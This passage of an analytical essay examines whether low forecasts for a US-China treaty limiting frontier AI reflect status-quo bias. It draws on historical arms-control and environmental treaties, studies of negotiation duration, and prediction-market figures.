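The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has the opposite record. Governments wrote it fairly quickly and mostly obey it, but it has never taken effect. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996. In the next 25 years, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested.

The treaty is not in force, but its monitoring network already operates. A commission that the signatories set up to prepare for the treaty runs stations around the world that detect tremors and sample the air. Bennett's interviewees attribute much of the taboo against testing to this network. Bennett adds that many states have lost the equipment and sites they would need to start testing again. The taboo could still weaken if governments come to doubt that old warheads still work.

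The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, and the holdouts include the United States, China and India. More than 170 states have ratified. Under a clause like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required 65 ratifications from any states, the treaty would have taken effect more than twenty years ago, with the same technology, military value and holdouts. It is therefore a slow treaty partly because of how this clause was drafted. Some nuclear powers wanted the clause because they did not want to be bound while India remained free to test, but none of the five conditions accounts for a requirement like this.

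The case separates whether a binding agreement takes effect from whether countries stop the activity, and a pessimist about AI may want to predict either one. The United States and China could in principle stop training larger models and monitor each other's data centres under a text that neither had ratified.

### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons had a chance to advance in November 2026, when the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva. António Guterres wanted negotiations on a binding agreement to start by the end of the year.

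Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Nearly 100 countries favoured a binding ban, but the United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate one, according to a press report excerpted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). Activists also blamed Russia. The conference ended early on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that countries have two years to suggest rules, which could be binding or optional.

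Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the new mandate a significant step forward because states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Both descriptions are accurate, since the talks had not reached drafting before, and nobody has promised that the draft will be binding.

The five conditions predict this result well. Armies want these weapons, the states that build them object, and a software update can turn a permitted drone into a forbidden one. But the landmine ban, which stalled in the same convention until willing governments took it elsewhere, suggests the decision-making rule also affects speed. A government with a veto can hold up an agreement to win something on an unrelated subject. Bennett's interviewees say this became common in the Conference on Disarmament during the 1990s. Before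 then, a state that objected usually tried to find allies first.

The supporters of a ban could copy the landmine campaign and negotiate outside the convention. They would probably get a treaty quickly, but without the main builders of the weapons.

### Three faults in the list

People drew up the list of five conditions by looking at treaties that succeeded. The political scientist Konken found that studies of why countries sign trade agreements had also looked only at the ones they signed. Konken's *Choosing not to conclude* (2021) therefore traced every trade negotiation with particular partners that the United States or Canada publicly launched between 1980 and 2020. It counted a negotiation as a failure if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no plans to meet in the next 12. By this measure 46% failed, after a combined total of at least 161 years of talks.

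Konken's explanations for the failures have little to do with what was under negotiation. Talks were likelier to fail after a change of leader and as the countries accumulated other trade agreements, because failure then did them less harm. A military coup ended Canada's talks with Thailand. Trade differs from arms control, and countries could replace these talks with others in a way that they could not replace an AI treaty between the two leading powers. Still, the study suggests that a list of conditions taken only from successes will miss the accidents that end negotiations. Bennett, who worked mainly from successes, did not try to weigh the factors against one another.

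The second fault is hindsight. The scores for landmines depend on the date chosen, and the treaty's success makes it tempting to choose 1996. In early 1994, an honest scorer would have put "No" under both substitutes and low military value. Two years later, the Red Cross study would have justified a "Yes". Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Finland's government would put "No".

The table's results also depend on this kind of choice. Of its 55 scores, 16 are question marks. If every question mark became a no for the fast agreements and a yes for the slow ones, the slow agreements would lead by 2.6 points to 2.2. The reverse choices would put the fast ones ahead by 4 points to 1.6, and three fast agreements would have all five conditions. A better test, which nobody seems to have done, would give scorers only documents from before each negotiation, so that they don't see how it ended.

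The third fault is that the conditions are correlated. A weapon's military value depends on what could replace it, so the first and third conditions partly measure the same thing. A government also consents more easily to giving up what it doesn't need. In 1963 the decision to leave out underground tests improved the treaty's score on four conditions, because it gave the nuclear powers a substitute, reduced what they gave up, removed the need for inspectors and made it possible for them to agree.

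AI has the same problem in reverse. It scores badly on substitutes, military value and consent largely because governments expect more capable AI to be extremely useful, so the three low scores are closer to one reason for pessimism than three.

### What statistical studies have found

Researchers have measured how long negotiations take, but none of the studies below tests the five conditions. Gilligan and Simonelli (2006), in *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations*, called systematic evidence "seriously lacking". They built a database of 170 multilateral negotiations, recording how long each took, who made the first proposal and how many states took part.

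Simonelli (2011) analysed 168 agreements in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*. When an organisation of governments, such as a UN agency, made the first proposal, security talks took longer and talks on other subjects took less time. This might be a slight reason not to start talks on an AI limit at the UN. But governments may take their hardest security problems to international organisations, which would produce the same pattern.

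The most detailed results come from trade. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took 28 months on average. They used a Cox model, a method that doctors also use to study survival. For talks that are still going on, it estimates how the chance of finishing in the next short period depends on the features of the talks:

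h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h(t) is the rate at which talks still under way at time t finish, h₀(t) is a baseline rate, each x is a feature such as the number of countries, and each β is the size of that feature's effect. The estimated β for the logarithm of the number of countries was −0.642, so doubling the number of countries multiplied the rate of finishing by about 0.64. Talks between countries in different regions finished at about half the rate of talks within a region. Richer countries and those more open to trade finished sooner. How much the partners already exported to one another made no measurable difference, so a larger stake in the outcome did not seem to speed up talks.

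World trade talks follow the same pattern. Twenty-three countries needed six months in 1947 to agree on cuts to 45,000 tariffs. The round that ended in 1994 had 123 participants and took 91 months.

If the estimate carried over to AI, which is a big assumption, talks between two states would finish at more than four times the rate of talks among twenty. A limit on frontier AI would need only a few governments to agree at first, an advantage that the list of five conditions omits. But the nuclear ban treaty came quickly despite its many participants, so the number of participants matters less when they already agree.

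There is some evidence that a narrow scope makes treaties faster. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation* finds that trade talks take longer when the agreement covers national policies as well as tariffs, and when the governments involved face more political constraints at home. A cap on AI training would reach far into national policy.

An end date may also help. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) reports on a random sample of agreements across different subjects. Agreements with no end date took twice as long to negotiate as agreements that had one or were otherwise short-term. The proposed explanation is that governments bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. Governments may also have put end dates on agreements that were easier to negotiate anyway. If the first explanation is right, a five-year cap on AI training would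 be quicker to negotiate than a permanent one, but governments would have to renew it when AI was more valuable.

Apart from Konken's, these studies share the list's fault of covering mainly agreements that governments concluded. They can help explain why some successful talks took longer than others, but they provide much less evidence about whether a given set of talks will succeed.

### How far five missing conditions should move an estimate

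An example with invented figures shows how much depends on the third fault. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 treaty proposals become fast treaties, so a proposal has a 10% chance if nothing else is known about it. Suppose also that a certain condition is missing in 20% of the fast cases and 60% of the others. Then 20 fast cases and 540 others lack the condition, so a proposal without it has a chance of 20 in 560, or about 3.6%.

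Suppose next that five conditions each have these same figures and that a proposal lacks all five. If the conditions are independent, each missing condition divides the odds by three, so together they divide the odds by 243. The chance falls from 10% to about 0.05%, or one in 2,200.

The 0.05% figure overstates the evidence because it assumes the five conditions are independent. If they always appeared together or were missing together, the other four would add no evidence beyond the first, and the chance would stay at 3.6%. If they amounted to two separate facts, it would be about 1.2%. The independence assumption accounts for the entire difference between 3.6% and 0.05%, and people who list five reasons for pessimism rarely mention it.

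| How the five missing conditions are related | Estimate, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| All reflect one fact | 3.6% |
| Two separate facts | 1.2% |
| Five separate facts | 0.05% |

The real treaties suggest that any one condition matters less than the invented figures imply. Low military value, the condition that best separates the groups, is missing in a third of the fast cases and 70% of the slow ones, counting question marks as half. Its absence would lower a 10% estimate to about 5%. The absence of a shock would barely change the estimate.

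The starting figure is also open to dispute. Konken's failure rate covers only talks that governments had publicly launched, and Konken thinks it is impossible to know how many ideas never got that far. A limit on AI development hasn't reached that stage, so its chance of success should start lower than that of a negotiation already under way.

The missing conditions could reasonably reduce the starting estimate for a development limit to between a half and an eighth of its original value. An estimate of 10% would fall to between about 1% and 5%, which is low, but twenty to a hundred times higher than the estimate that treats the conditions as independent. The reduction should be much smaller for a notice agreement, since most of the conditions hardly apply to it.

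The estimate should also change when the facts change. With the same invented figures, gaining one condition would raise a proposal's estimate from 10% to about 18%. The history of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that a change in what the leading powers will accept should shift the estimate by more than that. An American or Chinese offer to let the other side's inspectors into data centres would be such a change, even if AI still had no substitute and every army still wanted it.

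## Whether pessimism about AI treaties is a forecasting bias

A low estimate for an AI treaty can be sound even if the treaty later happens, because about one in ten of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance will happen. Status-quo bias is a tendency to underestimate the probability of change. A biased forecaster and a calibrated one can both give a treaty a 5% chance, so one surprising treaty doesn't show whether a forecaster is biased.

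Suppose governments consider twenty treaties, each with a true 5% chance of success, and the outcomes are independent. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%. If one does, its supporters will correctly remember that nearly everyone doubted them, but the doubters were right to give it a 5% chance.

If forecasters say 5% when the true chance is 15%, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds. That is only one and a half times the chance with calibrated forecasters, so seeing at least one success is weak evidence of bias.

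The number of surprises is more informative, provided one also knows the number of failures. If experts gave each proposed treaty a 5% chance, five successes out of twenty would be strong evidence that they were too pessimistic, since a true chance of 5% would produce at least that many only about once in 400 tries. Five successes out of a hundred would match their forecast. People who list treaties that surprised the experts rarely count the proposals that failed as expected, so their lists are consistent with both pessimistic bias and accurate forecasting.

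A surprise does refute anyone who said "impossible", and a good deal of the pessimism about past treaties took that form.

### What people said before the surprises

The 1963 test ban is the best-documented case, because people said publicly what they expected while the outcome was still open. On 8 May a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he shared the "general feeling" that the prospects for a test ban were zero, and he replied that he was "not hopeful at all" (Kennedy, 1963, *The President's News Conference*). Earlier that year, according to Time, he had called his hopes "somewhat dimmed", so he was growing gloomier as the treaty approached. Negotiators agreed on the text eleven weeks after the press conference.

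Kennedy was talking about a ban with inspections, though, since he went on to complain that the argument over the number of inspections had stalled. He was right that such a ban was out of reach, but he did not mention the narrower ban that both sides accepted that July.

Craig Hosmer, who spoke for the Republicans in Congress on the test ban, has less of an excuse. When Kennedy announced the Moscow talks in June, Hosmer said that going there "hat in hand" would "prove fruitless", citing the entire history of negotiating with communists, according to *Test-Ban Talks in Moscow Agreed* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper the Press. The talks produced a treaty within about six weeks of the announcement.

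Evidence of pessimism about the INF Treaty comes mostly from later accounts. In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union have any intermediate-range missiles. A diplomat quoted in ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016) recalls that people thought the Soviets would never accept anything close to this and saw the proposal as an attempt to sabotage the talks. On-site inspection also seemed unattainable. In 1987 the Soviet government agreed to intrusive inspections, surprising the Americans who had proposed them, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

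But the sceptics of 1981 were right for several years. The talks broke down at the end of 1983, and Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, call the first two years "dismal". They attribute much of the later success to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and questioned the cost of the Soviet military when the economy was in trouble. They also write that few people in 1981 would have predicted the result. It was hard to predict because it depended partly on who would be running the Soviet Union four years later. In 1981, it was correct to give a low probability to a treaty by 1983, and at least defensible to give a low probability to one by 1987.

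The landmine ban has a similar history. Erickson writes in *Changing History* that people had considered it impossible less than a decade before 1997. But governments had discussed restricting mines in the 1970s, when smaller states such as Sweden wanted prohibitions and the superpowers resisted. A prediction of failure made then would have been correct for twenty years.

The best-known evidence of doubt about the landmine campaign is weaker than it looks. The Quaker United Nations Office says most governments in 1992 expected the campaign to fail, but its source is a 2008 chapter by Jody Williams and Stephen Goose, two of the campaign's leaders. The Red Cross's military experts provide better evidence, because they said in January 1994, before anyone knew the outcome, that there was no alternative to mines.

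Benedick, who helped negotiate the Montreal Protocol, wrote in *Ozone Diplomacy*, his history of the talks, that knowledgeable observers had long thought such an agreement impossible, but the claim makes his own work look more impressive. The industry's statements from the time show that it opposed deep cuts, which is different from predicting that the treaty would fail.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets rules for exporting conventional weapons, came as a surprise, but it took more than a decade. Brian Wood, who led Amnesty International's work on arms control, recalls presenting a draft to UN members in 2000. "We were laughed at by the disarmament experts," he says in Amnesty International's *The long journey towards an Arms Trade Treaty*. Governments failed to agree on the treaty in July 2012, but the General Assembly adopted it in April 2013.

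Wood adds that experts always dismiss new treaty ideas at first. If so, their dismissal can't help us predict which ideas will succeed, because they dismissed the ones that failed too. Campaigners whose treaties failed have seldom written about being dismissed, so most accounts of it come from successful campaigns.

All these cases also depend on the period a forecast covers. Suppose a treaty has a 10% chance of being agreed each year and is agreed in the tenth. A forecaster who said "probably not this year" every January was wrong in one forecast out of ten, as often as a calibrated forecaster should be.

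### Agreements that were due and did not come

Some expectations about treaties were too optimistic. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a treaty against making more plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. The Conference on Disarmament set up a committee in 1998 that met for a few weeks. In 2000 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty called for the new treaty to be finished within five years, but governments have never agreed on a text. Pakistan, which thinks a freeze would lock in India's larger stocks, has blocked the talks for much of the time since then.

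Governments also tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. They began negotiating a protocol in 1995 and aimed to finish before a review conference in November 2001. The chairman had a complete draft in spring 2001, but the United States rejected it in July and the talks collapsed.

The plastics treaty had an even clearer deadline. In March 2022 the UN's environment assembly set the end of 2024 as the target for a binding agreement on plastic pollution. Negotiators missed that deadline in Busan, and another session in Geneva in August 2025 also ended without an agreed text.

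These three cases have the same weakness as the campaigners' memories. An official target is a hope, and some of the diplomats who accepted it presumably had doubts. But a habit of underrating change can't explain why governments set targets they went on to miss. Official optimism and expert pessimism both produce errors, so collecting only one kind of error will make the evidence seem to show a bias in that direction.

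### What forecasters say about AI

Metaculus is a website that combines many people's estimates of future events. Its question *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". In October 2024, forecasters put the chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty by 2030 at 20%. By August 2025, when Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed the question with 22 forecasters, the estimate had fallen to 16%.

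A nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, requires the two countries only to sign a treaty. In January 2025, its 19 forecasters gave a 35% chance of that by 2030. In August, 26 forecasters gave 26%, ten points above that month's estimate for being party to a treaty. Part of that gap makes sense, because an American president can sign a treaty that the Senate never approves. Part of it may also be chance, because so few people answered each question.

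More people have answered the questions about limits. In June 2026, 144 Metaculus forecasters gave a 9% chance to "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" and 110 gave 5% to "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?" The second figure is lower despite the extra year, presumably because "treaty" is stricter than "agreement" and AGI is a narrower target than frontier AI.

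In March 2026, Manifold's small play-money market *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* put the probability of a halt by the end of 2033 at 23%. A "yes" outcome requires a public agreement with serious enforcement, which should be harder to satisfy than the Metaculus questions, but the market allows much more time.

One can adjust for the different deadlines by assuming that the chance is the same each year. If P is the chance over T years, the chance per year is

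h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

| What has to happen | Source and date | Forecasters | Chance | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China party to a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, by 2030 | Metaculus, August 2025 | 22 | 16% | 4% |
| Both sign such a treaty, before 2030 | Metaculus, August 2025 | 26 | 26% | 7% |
| Both agree to limit frontier AI development, before 2029 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 144 | 9% | 4% |
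| Both sign a treaty limiting AGI, before 2030 | Metaculus, June 2026 | 110 | 5% | 1.4% |
| International halt to frontier AGI development, by the end of 2033 | Manifold, March 2026 | Small market | 23% | 3% |

The forecasts in the first, third and last rows are 16%, 9% and 23%, but they all come to 3% or 4% a year. Quoting one of them without its deadline can therefore make forecasters look optimistic or pessimistic.

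The same adjustment explains most of an apparent rise in pessimism about a new AI safety organization. Metaculus' *Will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* covers a body created before 2029 with at least three G7 countries as members. The forecast was 46.4% in September 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), and 35% in July 2026, with 86 forecasters. But the implied chance per year fell only from about 17% to 16%. Forecasts like this should fall as the deadline approaches, and that accounts for most of the decline.

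All these estimates predate the summits of September and November 2026. In early September, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) described a "prevailing assumption" that cooperation with Beijing on frontier AI risks was impossible. By the end of the month, the US and China had begun a dialogue (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*). The assumption was therefore wrong about talks, though it has not yet been tested on limits on AI. Thorbecke had also cited a Reuters report that talks could begin that month, so the dialogue should have come as little surprise to attentive readers.

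Experts outside the forecasting sites are pessimistic too. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 362 foreign policy specialists between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report that more than 80% expected little coherence in AI governance by 2035. More than 70% thought that a serious accident or a binding treaty would increase coherence. About 84% of those who gave a location lived in North America, so the survey mostly reflects views from there.

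### What research on forecasting has found

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over nearly two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he found that about 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they had called certain did not.

That is a strong reason to distrust the word "impossible", but the 15% doesn't carry over directly to treaties. Many of Tetlock's questions offered three outcomes, such as a country's spending going up, going down or staying about the same, so even a badly chosen answer had a fair chance of being right. Most proposed treaties start with a much lower chance of being agreed. Tetlock also found that simple formulas projecting recent trends beat the experts, so it is often sensible to expect those trends to continue. The experts' accuracy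 fell towards guesswork when they forecast about five years ahead, so any estimate for 2035, high or low, deserves little weight.

Political upheavals are harder to predict when people hide what they want. In early 1990 a German polling institute asked East Germans whether they had expected the peaceful revolution a year before it happened. Only 5% said yes, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran discusses the survey and argues that citizens had hidden their opposition from each other, so few of them knew how close the government was to falling.

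Negotiators have a similar reason to hide what they would accept. A government that admits it would accept inspectors weakens its bargaining position, so its public position looks more rigid than its real one. This could explain why the Soviet concession in 1987 surprised the Americans. It also gives some reason to raise a low estimate of the chances of an AI treaty, since Chinese or American officials may be more willing to accept limits than they admit. But a government can also seem more willing than it is, by praising limits that it expects the other side to refuse.

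Forecasters have also badly underestimated progress in AI itself. A 2022 tournament included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reports that the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. One such miss, like one surprising treaty, proves little about bias, and this one concerned technology rather than politics. Faster progress could raise the chance of a treaty by bringing shocks sooner, or lower it by leaving governments less time to negotiate.

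AI forecasters may eventually help. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but nobody yet knows how far this success extends to unusual ones. A treaty between two rivals on a new technology is a highly unusual case. Testing AI forecasters on past treaties is also difficult, because a model trained on text about the Montreal Protocol can reproduce the outcome instead of forecasting it.

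### Facts about AI and the lack of a precedent

A reason for pessimism is stronger if it would still hold under different leaders. "No government has ever agreed to this" is a weak reason, because it was true of every new kind of treaty before governments signed the first one.

The objection about military value is the strongest of the five because it is about the technology itself rather than generals' opinions, which can change quickly, as they did about mines.

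Advanced AI does also lack substitutes, at least for a treaty that limits development. But pessimists often also predict that nobody will find a safe way to get the benefits. The chemical industry made a similar prediction about replacements for CFCs, which arrived several years sooner than it predicted.

The objection that an AI treaty would be hard to verify rests partly on facts about software, since models are easy to copy and training keeps getting more efficient. It also rests on the claim that no great power would let a rival's inspectors into its data centres. That claim is based on precedent, and people believed much the same about Soviet missile sites until the 1987 INF Treaty allowed American inspections.

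AI has not caused a visible shock so far, but a single event could change that. The difficulty of tracing an AI accident to its cause is inherent to the technology and would remain after one happened.

Whether major powers consent to a treaty depends mostly on current politics. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, call an agreement between the United States and China the most likely route to binding rules but "a dim prospect, given the state of U.S.-China relations". The Metaculus question about a new organisation lists four main factors, three of which concern opposition from the US government or from David Sacks, an adviser to Trump.

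Current politics is good evidence for short-term forecasts. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so the 9% estimate for an agreement before 2029 covers almost exactly the time he has left. Current politics is much weaker evidence about 2035, because Americans will elect a president twice before then. A pessimist who cites Trump's views as a reason to expect no treaty by 2035 is probably showing status-quo bias.

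The common objection that Washington and Beijing will never trust each other is also weaker than it sounds. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact can work without trust if it sets shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Each side only needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Reagan's and Gorbachev's governments did not trust each other either, which is why they wanted inspectors.

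### Were the earlier sceptics any different?

Pessimists about AI treaties can fairly say that they aren't repeating Hosmer's mistake. He argued from the record of talks with communists, while they point to specific ways AI differs from what past treaties covered, such as software that spreads in seconds and a technology that every army wants. These differences would exist even if Trump and Xi were close friends.

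They can also point out that some of the surprising treaties avoided an obstacle without removing it. The test ban left out underground explosions, and the landmine ban went ahead without Russia and China. If an AI agreement avoided its obstacles in the same way, it would probably be a promise to share warnings or to keep humans involved in some military decisions. Governments have already moved in this direction. The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons came after months of Chinese resistance to arms talks, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Several more surprises of this kind would not be a reason to raise a 5% estimate for a development limit.

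Optimists answer that earlier sceptics, who knew their subjects, also named real differences. Officers said that nothing could replace landmines, electronics firms had no substitute for CFCs in cleaning circuit boards, and the Soviet Union was one of the most secretive states in the world. The INF Treaty also went further than its supporters had first hoped. NATO originally wanted only the lowest equal limits on the missiles, but the treaty eliminated them on both sides.

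An optimist can add that a smaller agreement could still limit development. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a threshold of roughly 10^26 to 10^27 operations, together with evidence of unusually advanced abilities, as a workable basis for rules. This threshold is at least a hundred times higher than the cap in the superintelligence draft. Such rules would leave much training legal, as the test ban left underground tests legal, but two governments could accept them more easily.

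The optimist is right that experts' specific reasons for pessimism can turn out to be wrong, but nobody knows how often they do, so the history supports only a modest correction. Suppose we think there is a one in four chance that forecasters are so biased that the true probability is three times their estimate. Their 9% estimate for an agreement to limit frontier AI before 2029 then becomes 0.75 × 9% + 0.25 × 27%, or 13.5%. Even with this fairly serious suspicion of bias, an agreement remains unlikely, but the expected benefit of preparing for one rises by half.

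### What would tell bias from good judgement

Some evidence would separate the two explanations, and a good deal of it could arrive before anyone signs an AI treaty.

| What to watch | If low estimates are calibrated | If they reflect status-quo bias |
|---|---|---|
| Many treaty proposals given about 5% | About one in twenty succeeds | Clearly more succeed |
| One estimate over several years | No predictable drift, apart from a slow fall when nothing happens | It keeps creeping upwards as news arrives |
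| One power offers to admit inspectors to its data centres | Estimates jump within days | Estimates barely move until talks are well under way |
| Engineers build chips that report only what kind of work they are doing | Pessimists raise their estimates | Pessimists switch to another objection |
| Smaller steps between the United States and China | They happen about as often as forecast | They happen more often than forecast |

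The test in the first row would be the most convincing, but it needs many proposed treaties. Suppose researchers collected sixty proposals that forecasters had given a 5% chance, and called the forecasters biased if six or more succeeded. If the true chance were 5%, the researchers would wrongly find bias about 8% of the time. If it were 15%, they would miss the bias about 10% of the time. With only twenty proposals, the errors would be much larger. Nobody seems to have assembled sixty such forecasts, and the set would have to include proposals that governments dropped before formal talks began.

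Forecasts about smaller steps could be checked sooner. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (2024) describes a project with Metaculus in which professional forecasters estimate the chances of confidence-building measures between the United States and China on AI and nuclear weapons. Forecasts on a few dozen such measures, with deadlines a year or two away, would show whether forecasters are generally biased against agreement long before 2035.

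Forecasters also have to give numerical probabilities. The questionnaire for CFR's survey *AI and the Next Global Order* includes a well-chosen question about whether a binding treaty on frontier AI, with checks beyond voluntary reporting, will be in force by 2035. But the answers range from "very unlikely" to "very likely". One respondent may use "very unlikely" for 1% and another for 15%, and if such a treaty is in force by 2035, nobody will be able to say how wrong either was.
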